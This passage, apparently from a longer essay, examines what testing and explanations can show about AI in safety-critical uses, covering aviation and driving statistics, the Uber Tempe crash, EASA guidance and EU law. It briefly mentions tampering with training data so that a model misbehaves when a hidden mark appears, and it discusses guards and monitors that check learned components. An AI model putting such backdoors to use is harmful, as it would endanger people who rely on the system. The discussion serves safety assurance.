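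The statement is weaker evidence of what caused the refusal. The bank could test the stated reason by running the model again, once with Steve's debts set to the average and once with his real debts but a different postcode. If only the change in his debts reverses the decision, the stated reason probably matches a real cause in his case. If the model wrote its reasoning before deciding, staff could also alter the sentence about debt in that reasoning and see whether the decision changes.

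Passing all these tests would still not establish that debt was the model's motivating reason, because having a motivating reason also requires having beliefs. Someone who follows Zerilli in treating the system as if it had beliefs, because this helps to predict its behavior, could reasonably say that debt was its reason in a looser sense.

If Steve's postcode changed the decision and his debts did not, even the looser claim would be wrong, though his debts might still justify refusing him.

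## Why test results may not be enough for safety

The bank can safely run Steve's file through a model again with one figure changed. Engineers have less freedom to experiment with a safety-critical system, whose failure can kill or injure people. Babic and colleagues would let people rely on a model they can't understand if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. Showing that a car or an aircraft is reliable means showing that dangerous failures are rare enough, but no practical amount of testing can show this for the rarest failures.

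### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, a statistician sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 100 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%.

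The same rule applies to hours of operation. A common target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to about 342 years.

The target is more reasonable than it sounds. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that barely met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many such systems.

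Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before its first failure. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies together would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how well a perfect record predicts future reliability. If engineers start with no idea of the failure rate, and a system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a billion hours without failure, the chance of another billion is therefore only one half.

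These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the tests resemble real use. If ten cars drive down the same sunny street every morning, their trips are not ten independent tests, and they don't show how the cars would handle snow.

Having three teams write separate versions of a program and letting the majority decide may not avoid the problem, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. Testing cannot easily rule out shared failures. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably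 not reveal it.

### What knowledge of the design adds

Engineers in conventional fields don't rely on test results alone. An engineer who has watched a steel cable hold ten tonnes can expect it to hold five, because a well-established theory connects load to strain. She can also make the cable stronger than necessary, keep the design simple and change only a little from one bridge to the next. Littlewood and Strigini describe all of these as reasons for confidence in a new product before it has its own record.

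A calculation shows how such grounds combine with testing. Suppose engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and they think a faulty one would fail about once in 1,000 hours. A faulty controller would then have about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 hours of tests. If the controller survives, the probability that it is faulty drops from 1% to about 0.05%. Engineers who knew nothing about the design and started with a 50% probability of a fault would still put it at about 5% after the same tests. The difference comes entirely from what the engineers knew beforehand.

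The calculation also depends on how often a faulty controller would fail. One that failed only once in a million hours would almost certainly pass the tests too, so passing them would give the engineers hardly any more reason for confidence.

Engineers can often make a structure safer by adding more steel, but software often has no equivalent, and a program that works for the numbers 5 and 10 may fail for 7. Littlewood and Strigini therefore doubted that anyone could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours for complex software, even with good methods, past experience and mathematical proofs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that international guidance on safety software also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such rates statistically. Software that isn't a black box has this problem too, and airlines already fly with software whose failure rate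 nobody has measured to that standard.

Engineers who write conventional software know what each part is for. Assurance is the evidence and argument offered to show that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that it requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for learned components.

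The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that engineers can't inspect the inside of a large network for gaps in what it has learned. They also have trouble saying which images its training covered, because almost any two images differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. Nobody could have calculated a safe number of stickers for the stop sign in Cummings's example the way an engineer calculates a safe load.

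Mechanistic interpretability could supply some of this knowledge. If researchers understood a pedestrian detector as well as Nanda and colleagues understood a tiny network that adds numbers, they might be able to predict which pedestrians it would miss.

### A benchmark score and a safety target

The National Academies put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph, at 97.0%. They compare this with the error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999% success, commonly required of safety-critical systems. The committee concludes that machine learning alone cannot close this gap.

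The conclusion is reasonable, but the two figures measure different things. ImageNet error rates are mistakes per photograph, whereas targets such as the one for airliners are dangerous failures of a whole system per hour. A car that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, and at an error rate of 3% it would misclassify 1,080 of them. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as taking a lorry for a bus, or misclassifying one image and getting the next one right a tenth of a second later. But the car might also misclassify a pedestrian in an unusual coat in every image for five seconds. The error rate per photograph doesn't separate the harmless mistakes from the dangerous ones.

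The score also measures how well a model labels photographs, including ones of dog breeds and musical instruments, rather than how well it drives. The 97.0% appears to be the share of photographs for which the right answer was among a model's five best guesses. With only one guess, the model the committee cites was right about 84% of the time.

The committee's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is to build systems that can meet a safety target even though their learned parts cannot. A car could carry radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, in case its camera system misses something. A learned component could also report its uncertainty about each input, so that the car slows down when uncertainty is high. This helps only if the reported uncertainty is accurate, and a network that has learned a shortcut may report low uncertainty when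 it is wrong.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Self-driving cars provide the best evidence for trusting a system on its record, because the safety standard they have to beat is much lower than the one for airliners. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is roughly one death in three million hours, about 300 times the airliner standard of one in a billion. Nonfatal injury crashes are much more common, so researchers can compare their rates after far fewer miles.

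Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Their study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered the 56.7 million miles that the taxis had driven in American cities without anyone at the wheel up to the end of January 2025. They took the taxi crashes from reports that companies must file with the American road-safety regulator.

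Compared with the estimate for human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The rate of crashes causing suspected serious injuries or worse was about 85% lower. For collisions with other vehicles at junctions, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower (uncertainty range: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

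These differences are large, and chance is a poor explanation for them. They count against the general claim that a system relying on learned components must be too unreliable for the road. A driver, passenger or regulator could take them as a good normative reason to prefer these cars to the average human driver in these places, without knowing how the cars' networks work.

Unlike a drug trial, the study did not assign journeys at random to a Waymo car or a human driver. The researchers matched places and types of road, but other differences may remain, such as the time of day. They also had to estimate how many crashes human drivers never reported. Several of them worked for Waymo, although independent researchers can check the crash reports.

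The mileage is too low to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. On average, human drivers have fewer than one fatal crash over that distance. Even if no Waymo car had been involved in a death, the 3/n rule would only have shown that the rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is several times the human rate. Showing that it was below one per 100 million would take about 300 million miles without a death, and more if any occurred.

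For familiar kinds of crash, fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since the same kinds of crash cause both. But a learned system could have a rare fault, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry, that kills people without first causing many minor injuries. A company also changes its software and expands to new places, so part of any long record comes from an older system on different roads. The study can't show how safe Waymo's cars would be in heavy snow, or how safe another company's cars would be.

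### Guarding a component or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assuring a system with learned components. From what they call the dependability perspective, engineers should trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler, well-understood safeguards. From the trustworthy perspective, engineers should try to assure the learned parts themselves, for instance by improving, testing or explaining them.

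A braking guard shows how the first approach works. Suppose a learned system steers a car at 20 metres per second and classifies the objects around it. The guard is a separate program, short enough for an engineer to check in full, that calculates the car's stopping distance, which is about 30 metres on a dry road. If radar detects something solid 40 metres ahead and the learned system has not started to slow the car, the guard applies the brakes. The guard can do this without identifying the object, and without anyone knowing why the learned system failed to react.

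The approach can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a failure requires both the learned system and the guard to fail, and they fail independently, their failure rates multiply. A learned system that fails dangerously once in 10,000 demands and a guard that fails once in 100,000 would together fail once in a billion. Testers could check the learned system's rate with about 30,000 trials without a failure. Independence is hard to ensure, however, as it was for programs written by separate teams. For example, heavy rain could cause errors in both the camera and the radar at once.

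A guard also needs information about the world. Radar can measure the distance to a solid object, but recognising a red light or a child about to run into the road usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that most systems need some of both approaches. Where a guard has to use a learned component, they recommend making it different from the main one and keeping its task narrow. Some guards also have no safe action to take, since an aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a car often can.

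Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should pursue "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They think making an opaque model trustworthy in itself is intractable. In a self-driving car, they would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the car is running.

Bloomfield and Rushby's case is stronger for cars than for general-purpose language models. A car's designer can list hazards, such as hitting someone, and measure distance and speed. Failure is harder to define for a language model that answers letters or writes software. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a checker for such a model would probably need AI too, so engineers would need grounds for trusting the checker. They also claim that making models trustworthy is intractable, but this is more a judgement than a demonstrated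 result, and progress in interpretability could change it.

### What investigators needed to know in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

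The investigators had to find out whether the car had detected her, why it had not braked in time, and why the operator had not intervened. The car's logs showed that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres per second. She was then roughly 110 metres away, and the car could have stopped in about 30 metres.

The system did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby recount from the investigators' timeline that it classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Uber's engineers had designed the system to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated her as if she had just appeared, and could not determine that she was crossing the car's path.

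The system detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 24 metres away. It then waited for a second, because the engineers had included a delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Immediate hard braking on a dry road could not have prevented the collision, but by the same arithmetic as before it would have cut the car's speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to about 19.

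The collision also had causes outside the automated system's calculations. The system's designers had not planned for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, which removed a guard of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. In most of Volvo's later simulations, Volvo's braking would have prevented the collision. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the Safety Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly.

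The investigators reached these findings by using logs of what each part of the system had passed to the next and asking the engineers why they had designed the parts as they did. They did not trace the calculations inside any neural network. In the terms used for Steve's loan, the logs showed causes and the engineers gave design reasons. This evidence was enough to identify several faults that Uber could correct. Uber could remove the delay or keep an object's earlier positions without knowing why the network had mistaken a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

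That last question still matters to anyone who wants to improve the network. Perhaps the bicycle's frame hid her legs, or perhaps the training images contained too few people pushing bicycles at night. Engineers could test both ideas by staging the scene again with and without the bicycle, but understanding the network better might reveal a fault they had not thought to test for.

The Tempe car was also fairly easy to investigate, because separate parts identified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, the logs might have contained only the images and the car's movements. Investigators could have seen that the car did not brake, but not whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian, mistaken her for something else or predicted her path wrongly. To find out, they would have had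 to rerun the network on altered images or examine its internal activity.

### Certifying explanations as well as predictions

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that finding some faults before a system goes into use requires examining more than its test results. They prove that a reliable model and a dangerous one can have identical results on every measure calculated from their predictions on the test data. These measures include accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

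Two simple braking systems show how the proof works. Each brakes if its score is above zero. "Obstacle" is 1 if there is something in the road, and "fault" is 1 if a particular sensor is broken:

Score A = 4 × obstacle − 2
Score B = 4 × obstacle − 5 × fault − 2

| Situation | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, sensor working | −2 | −2 |
| Obstacle, sensor working | 2 | 2 |
| Obstacle, sensor broken | 2 | −3 |

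If the sensor never broke during testing, A and B gave the same answer every time, so no statistic based on those answers could tell them apart. When the sensor breaks on the road, B drives into the obstacle. Shakhovska and colleagues propose a certificate that would measure how sensitive each score is to each input. It would show the difference between the systems, because A's sensitivity to the fault signal is 0 and B's is −5. They add that the problem can occur even when the signal is not completely absent from the tests. In their experiments, when a signal varied only slightly, the measures based on predictions still barely changed, while the difference in sensitivity remained large.

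The proof is sound, and it supports the critics of testing on an important point. Even three billion more tests of the same kind would not distinguish A from B. The faults it covers are also realistic. Someone might tamper with the training data so that a model misbehaves when a particular mark appears in its input, or a model might learn a shortcut that is rare in the test data but common in use.

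But engineers could find B's fault without looking inside it, by setting the fault signal to 1, running the system and seeing that it fails to brake. Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem excludes this test by definition, because it covers only results on the original test distribution. They nevertheless suggest that, under those limits, nobody could certify a model against such faults before use if its owner lets outsiders see only its outputs. An outsider who can submit her own inputs is not bound by those limits. She may still miss the fault if it depends on an unusual combination of thousands of pixels, because she would have to guess the combination. Access to the model's weights could help her find it.

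Reading sensitivities is no guarantee either. Suppose a third system has this score:

Score C = 4 × obstacle − 10 × max(0, fault − 0.5) − 2

When the fault signal is 0, a small change to it makes no difference, so C's sensitivity to it there is 0, like A's. When the signal is 1, C's score with an obstacle is −3, and it fails to brake, like B. C would therefore pass a certification based only on sensitivities at the test cases. Engineers would have to read the whole formula or test C with a broken sensor to find the problem.

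The certificate also needs a standard of comparison. Shakhovska and colleagues measure how far a model's sensitivities have moved from a reference profile, so a model that was already wrong when the reference was recorded can pass by staying the same. If the pneumonia networks had learned the asthma rule, they would have kept an excellent score as long as they kept using the rule.

Their experiments give some support to checking both kinds of evidence. Measures of prediction failed when conditions drifted from those in the training data, whereas measures of explanation failed when data were scarce or engineers had compressed the model. The most directly useful result came from a monitor that used only unlabelled inputs and predicted rising errors in a model of climate debate up to six years ahead. When the team used the monitor to decide when a model should decline to answer, errors fell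 by 28%. The monitor detected changes in conditions, so a safety engineer could use it without an explanation of any single prediction.

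## What safety rules require to be explained

No practical amount of testing can rule out the rarest failures, so safety regulators also want other evidence, including explanations. Their rules differ in what a company has to explain, to whom and for what purpose. European guidance for aviation covers all three in some detail.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper on what it expects to require of companies before it approves a system with learned components. EASA defines explainability there as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. How much detail to give, and when, depends on who needs the information.

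Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand in detail how the system works. EASA wants them to be able to establish causal links between a model's inputs and outputs, find the conditions in which it performs badly, detect bias and explain errors. Investigators also have to determine the system's role in an accident. For image-processing networks, the concept paper mentions saliency maps and local approximations such as LIME, but only as examples.

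Pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work with the system need less detail. Their explanations should help them predict and understand what the system does and build trust in it, although EASA recognises that a warning about a malfunction won't increase trust. An explanation for a proposed diversion to another airport might include the system's goal, the source of its weather data and the weight given to each factor, so that the pilot can judge whether to divert. The crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. When there is no time to spare, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, and pilots have to rely on what they learned about the system in training.

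A system that recommends or takes actions needs a new kind of explanation for the crew, but one that only improves a display does not. A fully autonomous aircraft would not need one in flight, because it would have no crew to use it. Engineers and investigators need their explanations in every case. EASA's list of audiences does not include passengers, so the agency does not ask companies to explain a decision to people merely because it affects them.

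EASA does not accept an explanation in place of other evidence, either. The concept paper calls explainability "impractical" unless a company has already established confidence in the system's performance. Aviation also grades components by how serious their failure would be, and EASA will at first not allow models trained on labelled examples in components with the two highest grades.

### Where the aviation rules stand

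The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA's plan for turning it into rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts with a general framework and then adapts the regulations for each part of aviation.

EASA published the general framework as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each field. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

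EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the paper to systems that operate with a remote human user or no human user, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

### Causal evidence for cars

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines what four documents require for cars. AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on how to argue that a learned component is safe. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when glare obscures a camera's view. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

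ISO/PAS 8800 contains the firmest demand for causal evidence. Clause 6.7.1 describes a chain in which some condition exposes a weakness in an AI component, the component makes an error, and the error spreads through the system. For example, low sun might expose a gap in a network's training, so that the network misses a pedestrian and the car fails to brake. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains. ISO 21448 also calls for engineers to list the conditions that can trigger a hazard.

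Other demands are looser. ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis as techniques engineers can use. Priyadershi and colleagues also infer from the clauses that an explanation should state the size of each effect and distinguish a root cause from a symptom, though the clauses don't say this explicitly. They read "causal" in Pearl's interventional sense and acknowledge that the documents would favour particular methods less on other readings.

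The study drew 19 criteria from the documents and assessed whether each of six kinds of explanation could meet them in principle. A structural causal model, which is a graph of causes and effects with equations attached, met 16 criteria and partly met the other three. SHAP met four, partly met six and failed nine. GradCAM, which highlights parts of an image, failed 14. The gap was widest for identifying hazards, where the causal model scored 8 points out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3. Causal methods also scored much higher for investigating incidents and managing data, but at the other four stages of a system's life they did no better than the best non-causal method.

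SHAP's ranked list of inputs doesn't contain the steps between the low sun and the failure to brake. Priyadershi and colleagues argue that SHAP can show only associations, but that claim is too strong for the interventional version.

They also tried three of the methods on a driving model, using 1,996 real clips and versions of them altered by seven disturbances, including fog, darkness and rain. Their causal model found a path from only three of the disturbances to a change in the car's course. With a looser statistical threshold, it also found one from fog. A plain comparison of the original and altered clips found an effect from all seven. They call this comparison correlational, but it is an intervention, because somebody changed the clips and measured the result. The test therefore supports the demand for causal evidence, but not a preference for a causal graph over a simple experiment.

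The scores themselves need an outside check. All four researchers work for NVIDIA, whose driving model they tested, and they did the scoring themselves.

### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many fields. Article 13 requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe a system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any means it has of explaining its output.

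Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Neither article requires a full account of what caused an output. A warning that a detector misses more pedestrians at night would help a company comply with both, even if nobody knew why it missed them.

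Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people who believe a decision has harmed them the right to a clear explanation, from the organisation that made it, of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right covers uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, but not safety components of critical infrastructure. It also doesn't cover someone injured because a car failed to brake, since the braking system is part of a product and not one of the listed uses.

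A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk obligations. They will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to safety components of products from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act works mainly through each sector's own rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the machinery rules do not yet contain equivalent duties and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

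### What a lender owes the person it refuses

Duties to explain decisions to the people affected existed before the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much explanation this required.

The EU Court of Justice gave a fuller answer in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation had to be concise and intelligible.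 The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

Because of the word "actually", a good argument composed afterwards, of the kind Babic and colleagues recommend for Tom's place in the kidney queue, would not satisfy this duty unless it also described how the firm had used the data. The duty's purpose is different from EASA's. Applicants need the information to check the data and contest the decision, whether or not it makes the scoring system safer.

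American lenders have a related duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) explains that a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and that saying the applicant's score was too low is not enough. A loan officer who looked only at Steve's score would therefore have to find out what lowered it.

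The rules ask for different kinds of rationale:

| Rule | What the explanation covers | Who receives it | Sense of "rationale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, for development and investigation | Links between inputs and outputs, errors, limits | Engineers, certifiers, investigators | Cause |
| EASA, for operation | The system's goal, sources and weighting of factors | Pilots, controllers | Cause and design reason |
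| The four automotive documents | The chain from a triggering condition to a hazard | Safety engineers, investigators | Cause |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Capabilities, limits, how to interpret outputs | Organisations that use the system, human overseers | Mostly facts about reliability, with causes where available |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Cause, and the organisation's motivating reasons |
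| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Which data the firm used and how | The person affected | Cause |
| American credit law | The principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | The lender's motivating reasons |

None of these rules requires a model to have had a motive. Where the rules do involve motives, they are an organisation's. The explanation duties also do not directly require a normative reason for an output, although a pilot or an applicant may use the explanation to judge whether there was one.

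### Finding faults

These duties are meant to find faults, help people oversee a system, investigate accidents and show respect for the people affected. Current methods work best for finding faults, because engineers can test whatever an explanation points to, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays.

A method that finds no fault offers much less reassurance. In the driving study, Priyadershi and colleagues examined failures in which the car went off course while the model's written reasons stayed the same. SHAP ranked the responsible disturbance among the top five features in 52.9% of the cases they compared. In one case, a change in brightness during a slow approach to a stop signal sent the predicted path more than 32 metres off course. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, so an engineer who checked only the top few features would have missed it.

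### Helping people oversee a system

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that operators need explanations to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation.

Hatherley and colleagues reported experiments that gave mixed evidence on whether explanations improve oversight. Pilots often have less time than radiologists to read an explanation. An airliner coming in to land at 70 metres per second travels 700 metres while a pilot reads for ten seconds.

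Explanations can help pilots make more correct decisions overall while making them worse at catching a system's mistakes. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, pilots accept 80 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 85 times. With explanations that always sound convincing, they accept 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 89 times. If rejecting a good suggestion wastes some fuel and accepting a bad one can cause a crash, the explanations have made flying more dangerous. Regulators would therefore need to know how often pilots catch the wrong suggestions, not only how often they decide correctly.

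Some of EASA's other requirements may help a pilot more. A system should indicate how confident it is in its output and detect when it is operating in conditions it wasn't designed for. A warning that the camera can't reliably see the runway gives the pilot a good reason to take over, and it takes a second to read. However, the warning's reliability depends on the monitor that triggers it.

### Investigating accidents

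For accident investigation, EASA asks for records of an airborne system's data, but not for explanations produced while the system is running. The data should be stored in memory that can survive a crash, and should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify where communication with the crew failed.

This division of labour is sensible because investigators who have the inputs and the exact version of the model can run it again with altered inputs, and don't have to depend on an explanation the system produced during the emergency. The investigators in Tempe also worked from logs.

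Automatic diagnosis is much less developed. Priyadershi and colleagues tried to use the signals that followed a disturbance to identify which disturbance had affected the driving model. They were right 30.4% of the time, and would have been right 30.8% of the time by always guessing the most common answer.

Without records, it can be impossible to answer even simple questions about why a system failed. In a hypothetical case published in Social Europe, a forklift's automatic brake fails to react when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes. The driver stops in time, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. A saliency map would be of little use in such an investigation if the image had not been saved.

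### Respect for the person affected

Lenders can often meet the court's standard in C-203/22 by changing an applicant's data and running the model again. Steve's bank could tell him that he would have got the loan if his debts had been less than 0.4 standard deviations above average, instead of 1.5, with his other figures unchanged. The bank would give the threshold as a sum of money. This explanation is short and exactly true of the formula, and a bank using a neural network could produce one in the same way.

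This kind of explanation can reveal a mistake in Steve's file or give him something to aim for. It wouldn't tell him why the bank should count debt as heavily as it does. If his postcode had decided the matter, the bank could truthfully say that he would have got the loan if he lived two streets away. That would explain the decision faithfully without justifying it, and it would give Steve strong grounds for a complaint.

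SHAP values suit this purpose less well. Steve couldn't tell from his value of 1.5 for debt alone what would have changed the decision.

### When an explanation becomes paperwork

Chung and colleagues warn that duties to explain could turn into "box-ticking". They argue that lawmakers ask for transparency without saying how good an explanation has to be, and that companies respond by buying explanation software that may be wrong or misleading. The resulting documentation would satisfy lawyers but be of little use to engineers. This criticism dates from 2024, before the AI Act was in force, but the adopted text of Article 13 doesn't set a measurable threshold for explanations either.

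EASA's concept paper describes at length how clear, detailed and timely an explanation for the crew should be. Only one sentence requires the company to ensure that each explanation is valid, and the paper does not suggest how to do this. Validity is the hardest of these properties to establish, and a company could follow all the advice on presentation and still give the crew a false explanation.

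The criteria for cars have a similar weakness. They test what type of explanation a method produces, so a causal graph whose arrows all point the wrong way would fully satisfy them because it contains a chain of causes. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and regard meeting their criteria as necessary but not sufficient.

Safety standards in England's National Health Service require a log of hazards and a written safety case, but don't define what counts as evidence that a model is interpretable. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding results from SHAP, LIME and saliency maps to these documents. A strange result might alert safety officers that a model relies on a shortcut. But a hospital could also file a reassuring chart without checking whether it accurately reflects how the model works.

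The criticism applies to some duties more than others. An inspector can play back a flight recorder and see whether the data are there, and an applicant can ask a lender to rerun the model with a different debt figure. Engineers could similarly test explanations meant to find faults by planting a known fault in a copy of the system, giving the explanation to colleagues who don't know about the fault, and counting how often those colleagues find it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, advises regulators not to treat explanation, human oversight and other evidence as "separate checklists", and adds that simply putting a person in the loop is not enough.
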